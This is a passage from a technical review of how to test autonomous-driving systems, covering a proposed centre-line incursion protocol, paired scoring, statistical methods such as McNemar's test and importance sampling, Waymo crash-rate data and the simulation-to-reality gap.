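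The researchers graded each case by how much time it left for a lane change, from more than 2.3 seconds for low-risk cases down to between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds for high-risk ones. They excluded anything shorter as impossible. This is a sensible way to spread cases over a range of difficulty, but the limit may be too generous. Both cars are 2 metres wide, so avoiding one that is directly ahead means moving 2 metres sideways. If the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 7.06 metres per second squared, the figure the researchers use as the limit for braking, this takes at least

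t = √(2 × 2 / 7.06) = 0.75 seconds

before any time to react. If the oncoming car filled the middle of the lane, a case that left 0.6 seconds would have no solution. A car that intruded only partly would leave more room.

The test also had no version in which the oncoming car stayed in its lane or returned to it. This omission seems to matter because a system can avoid collisions and still overreact. When tested on another hazard, a car cutting in from the next lane, Autoware never collided with the car, but Liu and colleagues judged that it overreacted 81% of the time.

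### A protocol for a car that drifts across the centre line

The following protocol combines the useful parts of these tests to check whether forecasting helps a driving model cope when an oncoming car leaves its lane on a two-lane road. The values are suggestions.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Angle of the incursion | Steep, medium, shallow |
| Time from crossing the line to a collision, if nobody reacts | 1, 2 or 4 seconds |
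| Visibility | In plain view, or hidden behind a lorry until the drift begins |
| What the oncoming car does next | Keeps going, or returns to its lane |

Crossing these features gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 incursions at each location. Two more runs, one for each level of visibility, have the same traffic but no incursion. Each of these runs is the match for 18 incursions, so the 36 pairs at a location are not independent, and the analysis should treat each location as a group.

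The angles matter because people in the Leeds driving simulator mostly avoided the other car when its path was steep or shallow but hit it when the angle was medium. Varying angle and timing independently shows whether a model does worse under uncertainty or only with short notice. The hidden version tests whether the model allows for a car it can't yet see, so each run should begin at least ten seconds before the incursion to let the model set its own approach speed.

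#### Making the two endings match

An oncoming car that keeps going and one that returns to its lane must behave identically until they diverge. Otherwise a model might pick up an accidental clue, such as a slightly different speed. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) shows a simple way to do this. It copied an entire simulated scene at a chosen instant and made the car ahead brake only in the copy, producing 4,200 copies from 700 scenarios. For the centre-line test, the simulator would copy the scene while the oncoming car is across the line, then make the car keep going in one version and return to its lane in the other.

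That study also shows why a trial run is useful. With the simulator's standard driver model, no cars collided, because the following driver always kept a very large gap. Testers should try a few existing planners first and adjust the timings if they all pass or all fail. They should not use the predictive model under test in this trial run, since that would bias the comparison.

In the main version, the oncoming driver follows a script and ignores the car under test, as a sleeping driver would. Extra runs should include a driver who notices and brakes or steers back, to show whether a planner does well only when the other driver helps.

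#### Separating possible from impossible

Before any model is tested, a search program given the oncoming car's full path should check whether the test car could avoid a collision within its real braking and grip limits. With one second's notice, this will sometimes be impossible. These cases should stay in the test, but with a separate score for impact speed.

A collision speed alone doesn't show how fast each vehicle was moving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulated encounter with a car going the wrong way, in which the Waymo car braked to a stop in its lane and the other car then hit it at 29 mph. Testers should therefore record the speeds of both vehicles. They should also record whether a swerve to avoid the collision hit anyone else.

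#### Scoring both halves of a pair

A model should pass a pair only if it avoids a collision in the version with the incursion and drives normally in the version without the incursion. Normal driving needs a definition, such as staying in the lane, never braking harder than 2 metres per second squared and losing less than two seconds.

*Language2Drive* (2026) tests whether driving models follow spoken-style instructions. It gives a model two different instructions in the same situation and counts the pair as completed only if the model carries out both. SimLingo completed about 8% of the individual instructions but only 1% of the pairs.

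In the oncoming-car test, paired scoring would prevent a model from ranking first by braking or swerving too readily. A model passes a pair only if it avoids the incursion and doesn't overreact in the matched scene without one. Suppose one model avoids 90 of 100 incursions but brakes or swerves needlessly in 60 of the 100 matched scenes. It can pass at most 40 pairs. Another model avoids 80 incursions and overreacts in 10 of the matched scenes, so it passes at least 70 pairs.

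Existing systems face a trade-off between avoiding collisions and completing the route. *AutoAgent0* reports that adding a safety check to a planner on Fail2Drive cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but also lowered the success rate from 63.4% to 60.0%. The check could reject a dangerous plan, but could only replace it with slowing down. Adding better hazard detection and a way to find alternative manoeuvres raised success to 83.4%, with 0.145 collisions per route. Reports should therefore give collision and success figures alongside the pair score.

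#### Comparing the right models

The test should include several versions of the predictive model:

- The full model.
- A version without learned or probabilistic forecasts, which assumes that every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction.
- Versions that each lack one other component, such as epistemic value or the expectation that drivers obey traffic norms.

The matched tests should include rival planners and a simple rule that brakes whenever anything enters the lane, all given the same information, computing time and tuning effort as the predictive models.

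The version that assumes constant speed and direction is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Once a car is heading across the line, this version predicts that the car will keep crossing, so it may do very well whenever the car keeps going. The full model could do better by slowing down or moving over before the car crosses, and by allowing for the possibility that the car will return. A test without returning cars could not show the second advantage.

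Results should be reported for each type of incursion as well as on average. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SimLingo with and without its written reasoning on the same routes of another benchmark, repeating each route several times. The reasoning clearly helped on 14.5% of routes, clearly hurt on 23.6%, and made no clear difference on the rest. Forecasting could likewise help with shallow drifts and hurt with steep ones, which an average near zero would hide.

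#### Keeping the real test secret

The developers can use the drifting car to build and tune their models. The main result should come from related kinds of events that they have never seen, such as a driver misjudging an overtaking gap, a van swerving around a pothole, or a trailer breaking loose. New angles and speeds for the original drift would test only whether a model can interpolate between cases used to develop it.

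People outside the development team should write these families. They should know the rules for a valid scenario, including that it must be solvable and have a twin without the hazard, but not which cases the model handles poorly. Fail2Drive's free toolbox lets researchers place objects and alter CARLA's scenarios without changing its code, although scripting some of these movements might take extra work.

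The developers should hand over a final version of each model, including its neural networks, traffic norms and starting beliefs, before the outsiders reveal anything. Schumann and colleagues wrote a new norm for the intersection in their third scenario, and an equivalent change here would effectively tell the model what to expect. The testers should also publish the measures, the rules for excluding a failed run and the planned analysis in advance. After the test, the families are no longer secret, so a revised model needs new ones.

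### Results that would count against the predictive model

The testers also need to decide in advance how large an advantage would matter. Suppose they choose five percentage points in the share of pairs passed. The possible results then have quite different meanings:

| Result on the hidden families | What to conclude |
|---|---|
| The full model beats the version without forecasts and the best rival by at least five points | Forecasting helps with this kind of hazard |
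| The full model beats its rivals but not the version without forecasts | The model is good, but forecasting isn't the reason |
| It gains when the car keeps going and loses as much when the car returns | It has learned to swerve early |
| It has an advantage with the drifting car but not in the hidden families | The advantage depends on familiarity |
| Every model passes almost every pair, or almost none | The test was too easy or too hard to decide |

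The clearest evidence against the claim would be that the full model does no better than the version without forecasts in the hidden families, in a test with enough pairs to rule out a five-point advantage. This result would apply only to vehicles that enter the car's lane, and forecasting might still help with hidden pedestrians. But supporters of active inference use the example of an oncoming car leaving its lane to explain how the model works. If forecasting doesn't help there, they would need to say where it does and specify the next test before running it.

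## How many tests are enough, and which ones

A driving model can complete hundreds of tests without a collision and still collide fairly often. Suppose it meets a car drifting over the centre line in 300 independent simulated encounters and avoids it every time. If its true collision rate were 1%, it would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of avoiding all 300 collisions. At a true rate of 2%, the chance would be 0.2%. So 300 encounters without a collision are strong evidence against a rate of 2%, but a rate of about 1% remains plausible.

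Under the "rule of three", a model that passes n independent tests without a failure could still have a failure rate p as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives np ≈ −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0 when p is small. Showing that a model collides in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision. For 300 encounters, the upper limit on the collision rate is 1% if there are no collisions and 1.6% if there is one.

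### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

Testers can often tell which of two models is better long before they can measure a very low collision rate. They run both models on the same scenarios and look at where the results differ. The matched tests, by contrast, run one model on a scenario with and without an unexpected element.

Here are invented results for 500 scenarios:

| | B avoids a collision | B crashes |
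|---|---|---|
| A avoids a collision | 358 | 30 |
| A crashes | 12 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 scenarios in which one model crashed and the other didn't. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that crashed, so the split between them would be like the split between heads and tails in 42 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 30 would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. The usual approximation gives a chi-squared statistic of (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

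Ignoring the pairing would hide this difference. A crashed 112 times in total and B 130 times. If each had been tested on a separate set of 500 scenarios, a gap that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. A's crash rate was 3.6 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 6.1 points, so the true advantage could be above or below five points, the threshold suggested for the centre-line test. With only 100 scenarios and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend almost 6 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero could not rule out a five-point advantage.

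Shi and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare ways of finding a world model's failures. Their method found a severe failure in 35 of 64 searches, compared with 26 for a standard search method. The p-value was 0.061, so the lead of nine searches could be due to chance. The method's lead over random sampling was far too large to be due to chance.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator can also give different results when it runs the same test twice. Averaging several runs of each scenario reduces this variation.

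### Many runs of a few events

The rule of three and McNemar's test both assume independent tests. If 25 of B's 30 solo crashes happened at the same sharp bend, those 25 would mostly be evidence about that bend.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only four of 52 scenarios were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

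A standard formula estimates how many independent tests a clustered set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same cluster. In the hidden-pedestrian experiment, each agent had 600 runs, 120 for each of five behaviours. If ρ were 0.2, those 600 runs would provide about as much information as 600 / (1 + 119 × 0.2) ≈ 24 independent runs.

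A simple analysis of such runs calculates one result for each behaviour and treats those results as the sample. The active inference agent's collision rate was lower than the reinforcement learning agent's by 56, 12, 28, 16 and 0 percentage points, an average of 22. Treating every run as independent gives an interval of about 18 to 26 points for this average, which is reasonable for these five behaviours. For pedestrian behaviour in general, the interval is −4 to 49 points, using the behaviours as the sample. The range for any one new behaviour would be wider.

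Even the wider interval assumes that the five behaviours are a random sample of what pedestrians do, but the researchers chose them by hand. Five behaviours are also too few for the simplest test to reach the usual 5% threshold. Even if one agent wins on all five, a fair coin would give five identical results 6% of the time (2 in 32).

Adding behaviours would help much more than adding runs. If new behaviours varied as much as these five, spreading the same 600 runs over 60 behaviours would cut the uncertainty to about a third. With that many, testers could also use a cluster bootstrap. They would repeatedly draw 60 behaviours at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average lead each time to see how much it varies. They would need to keep all of a behaviour's runs together, because drawing runs individually would treat them as independent again.

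### Weighting results by exposure

A model can do better than another in tests of a rare hazard and still crash more often overall. Suppose cars meet a certain hazard once in 10,000 trips. Model A crashes in 5% of these encounters and model B in 25%. But A often brakes for no good reason, and these false alarms cause a crash once in 20,000 trips. B's false alarms cause a crash once in 100,000 trips. Over a million trips, the hazard and the false alarms together would cause about 55 crashes for A and 35 for B.

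| Per 100,000 trips | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with the hazard | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes in those encounters | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Crashes caused by false alarms | 5 | 1 |
| All crashes | 5.5 | 3.5 |

A's better handling of the hazard prevents two crashes per 100,000 trips, but its false alarms cause four more than B's. A would have fewer crashes overall only if the hazard occurred more than 20 times per 100,000 trips. The better model can therefore differ between cities, depending on how common the hazard is in each.

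Crash severity could also reverse the ranking. When the hazard is an oncoming car and false alarms cause minor rear-end collisions, A would do less harm overall if hitting the oncoming car were, on average, more than twice as harmful as a false-alarm crash.

For a longer list of situations, the overall crash rate is the sum of each situation's exposure multiplied by the model's crash rate in it. An unweighted average across a benchmark's scenarios treats them as equally common. This is fine for finding weaknesses, but not for deciding which model is safer to put on the road.

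### Importance sampling

It takes roughly 30 crashes to estimate a crash rate to within about 30% at 90% confidence, because the relative random error shrinks with the square root of the number of crashes. In ordinary simulated traffic, the hazard would cause model A to crash once in 200,000 trips, so observing 30 crashes would take about six million trips.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making the hazard more common in the test than on the road, then weighting the results to correct for the change:

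crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ I(x) p(x) / q(x)

Each x is one simulated trip and n is the number of trips. I(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. p(x) is the probability of that trip in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose the hazard appears in half of 1,000 simulated trips, and A crashes in 25 of those 500. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.5 crashes per 100,000 trips, which is the correct figure for the hazard.

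However, the test would probably miss A's larger problem, which is false alarms. They cause a crash once in 20,000 trips, so the 500 ordinary trips have only a 2.5% chance of including such a crash. If one did occur, its weight would be about 2, and the estimate would jump to about 200 crashes per 100,000 trips. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but in most repetitions A would appear safer than B. The testers would also need to oversample situations that tend to trigger false alarms, such as harmless drifts towards the line.

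*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) deals with the related problem of how far to trust a weighted estimate from a limited number of samples. It discusses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the estimate's error while assuming only the range of the results. For A's 1,000 trips, the inequality shows only that the true crash rate is at most about 7.7 percentage points above the estimate. That limit is too loose to be useful here, but it is a warning that 1,000 trips can't rule out other kinds of crash.

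Importance sampling also requires accurate probabilities. If a hazard is assumed to occur once in 10,000 trips but actually occurs once in 1,000, the estimated rate of crashes from that hazard will be ten times too low. And if the test never includes a trailer breaking loose, weighting the results can't account for the crashes that loose trailers cause.

Another method, subset simulation, splits a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. Suppose a car comes within 2 metres of another road user in 10% of encounters, within 1 metre in 10% of those, within half a metre in 10% of those, and collides in 10% of those. The collision rate is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The simulator starts each stage from the closest encounters in the previous one, so it needs far fewer runs to estimate each 10% than to estimate the 1 in 10,000 directly. Practitioners who commented on the method for *From Research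 to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, said they already used similar techniques but found them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

### Adversaries that learn when to cause trouble

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) is the best-known attempt to solve this problem for long, complex drives. In its simulated traffic, most cars behave like recorded human drivers. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Importance-sampling weights then correct for how much more often these moves occur than in ordinary traffic.

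Training the network was hard because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the critical moments learned how to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

On a simulated two-lane highway, with 400 metres of driving in each test, they compared the adversaries with ordinary simulated traffic:

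| | Ordinary traffic | Learned adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million tests, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Tests needed for an estimate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test, as did the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact. The adversaries caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic but reduced the number of tests only by a factor of about 2,100, probably because the weights vary and a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate the estimate. By a rough calculation, it took about 290 crashes with the adversaries to match the precision of 30 in ordinary traffic.

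More crashes didn't always mean a better test. When Feng and colleagues trained the adversaries only on data from the adversaries' latest behaviour, the crash rate in training rose, but the weighted estimate was too low.

They also tested a real car running Autoware on two test tracks, adding virtual cars to what it detected. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track.

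This is strong evidence that weighted adversaries can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. But the researchers checked the method against simulated traffic built from driving data, so the results show that it reproduces the simulator's crash rate, not necessarily the rate on the road. The estimate would also leave out any kind of behaviour missing from the traffic model. The researchers mostly varied the other vehicles and the road layout, though they suggest that the method could extend to conditions such as weather.

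### Finding failures without estimating their rate

Engineers often need examples of failures more than a precise failure rate, and some methods look only for examples. In a separate search, Feng and colleagues had a network control the eight cars nearest the test car and rewarded it for every crash. In one case, three cars boxed in the test car until it crashed. Such a crash is therefore possible, but the number of crashes the network caused does not indicate how common they would be.

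Adaptive stress testing is a similar search that also takes likelihood into account. A program chooses a series of disturbances, such as sensor errors or other drivers' movements. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it tends to find the more plausible failures.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system using adaptive stress testing and a method that produces failures with a generative model. Both methods found failures where ordinary random simulation found none. The researchers then looked for patterns shared by the sensor errors in these failures, so that engineers could reproduce the same problems in other scenarios.

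Random testing is still useful because, if it finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Failures found by a search can't be used to calculate that limit.

| Method | Estimates a failure rate? |
|---|---|
| Random sampling from realistic traffic | Yes, but slowly for rare failures |
| Importance sampling, including Feng and colleagues' weighted adversaries | Yes |
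| Subset simulation | Yes |
| Adaptive stress testing | No, it finds plausible failures |
| Feng and colleagues' search for crashes | No |
| Shi and colleagues' search for world-model failures | No |

Shi and colleagues warn that "validity does not imply prevalence", meaning that an input can be valid in their simulated environment without being common in use.

#### Cases built to defeat one model

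Searching for scenarios that make one model fail biases a comparison with other models even more than selecting scenes by that model's surprise, because the model fails every scenario the search keeps.

Testers can search for scenarios that make each model fail, using the same amount of computing for each, then pool the scenarios and run both models on all of them. This is fairer, but one model's failures may be easier for the search to find. The pooled score also isn't a crash rate, because the pool doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs.

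Weighting can remove the bias in principle. Feng and colleagues trained adversaries against one driving model, then used them to test a second without retraining. They still got an accurate estimate, about 1,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. But if the second model had very different weaknesses, the adversaries might rarely expose them, and the estimate could depend on one or two heavily weighted crashes, as with A's false alarms.

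### What road mileage can show

Driving on real roads avoids the need to model traffic, but it takes a very long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no worse than the US rate. That rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Feng and colleagues cite their work as showing that validation takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

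At the time, 275 million miles seemed out of reach. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company says this is too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet with one or two deaths might be much safer than human drivers or might just have been lucky.

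Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. The intervals below are rough calculations from the totals that Waymo publishes:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |

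These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Their size depends partly on how Waymo constructs the benchmark, which covers the same areas, excludes freeways and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that estimate, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study mentioned earlier also gives intervals for separate types of crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. A ratio below 1 means that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than people:

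| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Waymo car hits the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 1.38 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall reduction is clear, but for head-on crashes the data are consistent with anything from 86% fewer than human drivers have to 38% more. Teoh and colleagues caution that their judgements were subjective and that the results may not apply to other companies or new locations. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduced the number of people who could be hurt.

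More mileage has since resolved some of the uncertainty. Waymo reports nine injury crashes involving cyclists up to June 2026, compared with 65 expected from human drivers. It also reports nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, but this difference is not statistically significant. So even 271 million miles is too little driving to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of these head-on crashes, the type most relevant to an oncoming car that crosses the centre line.

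Crash rates are available only for companies that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, so it covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA but does not measure rates. Such a comparison is easy to misread. Head-on crashes make up about 11% of Waymo's airbag crashes, compared with 3% in the human benchmark, but their share is larger because other crashes have fallen so sharply.

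### Why fleet totals can't credit one component

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people face, because their crash rate is so much lower than people's. This argument is good for common situations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's latest figures, these account for about 40% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so reducing them has a big effect on the total.

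Rare situations have little effect on the overall injury rate. Suppose a hazard causes 2% of people's injury crashes, and Waymo's cars handle it five times worse than people do. If the cars' other crashes stayed at about the current rate, their overall injury rate would still be more than 70% below the human benchmark.

The same problem makes it hard to see the benefit of a new component. Suppose better forecasting halves the crashes from a hazard that causes 2% of Waymo's injury crashes. The total injury crash rate then falls by 1%, from 0.67 per million miles to about 0.663. Distinguishing those rates would take at least 75,000 injury crashes, or more than 100 billion miles of driving, with each version of the software.

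A lower crash rate can have many causes besides better forecasting. Waymo's cars have sensors pointing in every direction, follow speed limits, never drive drunk and can get information from remote staff. The company also pools results from different software releases, because dividing the mileage would make each estimate less precise. Even a sudden drop in the crash rate after a new release would be hard to attribute to forecasting if engineers had changed other things at the same time.

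The public data include crashes but not encounters that ended without one. Nine head-on crashes would be an excellent record if oncoming cars had crossed into a Waymo car's path 10,000 times, but a poor one if they had done so only 12 times. To judge how well the cars handle this hazard, researchers would need a record of every such encounter, including the software version and what the car did.

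Such records would also provide the exposure figures needed for simulated tests. If a fleet met a hazard ten times in 100,000 trips, the true frequency would probably be between 5 and 18 per 100,000. In the earlier example, A has fewer crashes than B only if the frequency is above 20 per 100,000, so even this rough estimate would favour B.

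## What simulated cases can and cannot show

A simulator can stage more head-on conflicts in an afternoon than a robotaxi fleet meets in years, without putting anyone in danger. It can also copy a scene at the moment an oncoming car crosses the line and continue it in two different ways, which is impossible with real cars. Simulation is therefore the only practical way to run most of the tests described so far.

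The fifth premise, that the results carry over to the road, needs separate evidence. Studies that repeated simulated tests with physical vehicles have covered only a few simple situations. In these studies, some failures seen in simulation also occurred with the physical vehicles, but a system that failed in simulation drove well in the physical test, and another crashed after passing in simulation.

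### Repeating simulated cases on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) made an early comparison between simulated tests and a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and carried on. In a simulated copy of a Californian test track, the researchers generated 1,294 versions of this encounter, varying when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the pause lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of the versions.

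The researchers then repeated seven versions on the real track, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two had been comfortably safe. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs, so repeating all 1,294 versions would have taken months.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
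|---|---|---|
| Runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Runs of cases that were safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

A simulator creates false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the system fails only in simulation. False confidence occurred in one run here, when the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. However, the other two runs of that case were safe, and in another case the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from variation between runs. Repeating each case many times in both settings would separate that variation from errors in the simulator.

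Even if only a small share of simulated passes are wrong, they can account for most of the real failures, because passes are much more common than failures. At the rates in the table, 20 of every 1,000 simulated cases would fail, and about 12 of those would also be unsafe on the track. The other 980 would pass, but about 65 of them would be unsafe on the track. The 65 is probably far too high, because most of the passed cases that the researchers repeated were close to failure. But if just 1.3% of the passes were wrong, the simulator would miss about as many real failures as it found.

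Fremont and colleagues also replayed the track data to find out what had gone wrong. In the run that hit the dummy, Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. In another unsafe run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. The researchers don't report why Apollo failed in the simulated versions, so a case that was unsafe both in simulation and on the track may have been unsafe for different reasons.

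### Where the reality gap enters

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what would happen in its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be simulated or real. Any of them could mislead a test in which an oncoming car crosses the centre line:

| Component | In the simulator | In reality | Error |
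|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | The road edge is flat and dry | The car swerves onto wet, sloping ground and slides | False confidence |
| Other road users | The oncoming driver notices and steers back | The driver is asleep | False confidence |
| Sensing | The car's software doesn't recognise the simulated headlights | It recognises real ones | False alarm |
| Localisation | The car has its exact position | A half-metre error makes the oncoming car seem to be in its own lane | False confidence |
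| Vehicle motion | The simulated tyres have too little grip for the swerve | The real tyres have enough | False alarm |
| Computing and control | The simulation pauses until the planner has finished | The oncoming car keeps moving while the planner works | False confidence |

Each mismatch could also cause the opposite error. If the simulated tyres had too much grip, for instance, an impossible swerve would look safe.

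Computing time matters especially for predictive models, because generating and comparing futures takes a lot of computation. If two cars approach each other at a combined 30 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by an extra 6 metres when a planner takes 0.2 seconds longer than assumed. In a simulator that pauses until the model finishes, even a delay as long as the neutral world model's 23 seconds per video would not affect the result.

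In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues published a review mapping 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests, selected from 4,195 publications. About 76% of the studies tried to reduce the gap, and some of these also measured it. The most common focus was sensing (84 studies), followed by the scenario (51). None focused mainly on localisation, though seven dealt with estimates of the car's position.

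The researchers sorted the studies' measures into four main families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported measures from more than one family, and three reported all four. While 107 studies compared sensor data or perception and 96 compared driving behaviour, such as the car's speed or path, only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

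The studies' narrow sets of measures leave a gap in the evidence as a whole, because a simulator can reproduce sensor readings, or even a car's usual speed and path, without reproducing its collisions accurately. They aren't necessarily a flaw in any one study, since a study of how rain affects lidar, for example, doesn't need to count crashes.

### Why realism doesn't guarantee the same verdict

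A difference in the images changes a test's verdict only if it changes what the car does enough to turn a pass into a failure. A simulator could show every tree in perfect detail without affecting the car's behavior or the verdict.

A difference between simulation and reality that is too small to see can matter much more than a visible one. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 10 metres per second and stops 0.3 metres short of a pedestrian. If the real brakes respond 0.05 seconds later than the simulated ones, the real car travels another 0.5 metres and hits the pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about small timing errors near a braking threshold.

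A real recording contains exactly what the sensors detected, but only from the path the recorded car took. When the car under test swerves, the simulator has to generate views that no camera captured and model how other road users respond. The recording therefore helps least during the evasive manoeuvre, where accuracy matters most in an emergency test.

The direct way to check simulated pass/fail results is to run the same driving system through matching physical tests, then count how often it passes only in simulation and how often it passes only in the physical test. Cases near the boundary between passing and failing should be counted separately, because an overall agreement rate of 95% could come mostly from easy cases.

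### The same course in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this kind of comparison with a miniature car on indoor tracks. They used four settings:

- In software testing, the car, its surroundings and its sensor data were all simulated.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moved around the track but received simulated sensor data.
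- In mixed-reality testing, the real car received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.
- In real testing, the car and the obstacles were both physical.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned by imitating about 50 recorded laps. The other found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. These are the failures on the harder of two courses, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it:

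| Setting | Camera system | Depth-sensor system |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

Software testing gave false alarms for the camera system and missed failures of the depth-sensor system. Neither system failed in any setting on the easier course, so a test with only that course would have found perfect agreement between the settings.

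Two further tests point to sensing as the main cause. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. In an unfamiliar room, the camera system completed all three runs in software but failed all three real runs and all three mixed-reality runs.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which uses a real car with simulated images, corrected large errors in vehicle motion. For example, the simulated car had turned left with a radius about 45% too small. Even with these errors corrected, the camera system failed every vehicle-in-the-loop run on the harder course.

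The samples are small. The camera system failed five times in software and never in reality, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For the depth-sensor system, the figure is about 8%. The researchers note that their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. Mixed reality looks promising for dangerous situations because a real car can hit a virtual obstacle without damage. However, every obstacle in these runs stood still, so the study doesn't show whether any simulated setting can reproduce an encounter with a driver who reacts.

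### Checking for the same evidence

A perception system can produce the same output from a real image and a simulated one for different reasons. For example, it might compute the steering angle from lane markings in the real image and from an odd patch of sky in the simulated one, so the outputs would no longer match if the sky changed.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to detect when a system relies on different evidence in simulated images than in real ones. The method looks for the smallest change to an image that shifts the system's output by a set amount. The parts that had to change show which evidence the output depends on. Applying the method to a real image and its simulated counterpart produces a map of these parts for each, and the distance between the two maps measures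 how much the evidence differs.

The method was applied to 96 pairs of street images, with simulated versions from ten image generators. The three systems under test estimated the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Agreement between a system's outputs was a poor guide to agreement between the maps. In 60 more pairs from other scenes, the rank correlation between output agreement and map agreement was between −0.07 and −0.02 for all three systems, where zero means no relationship. For two of the three, visual similarity was also a poor guide to map agreement.

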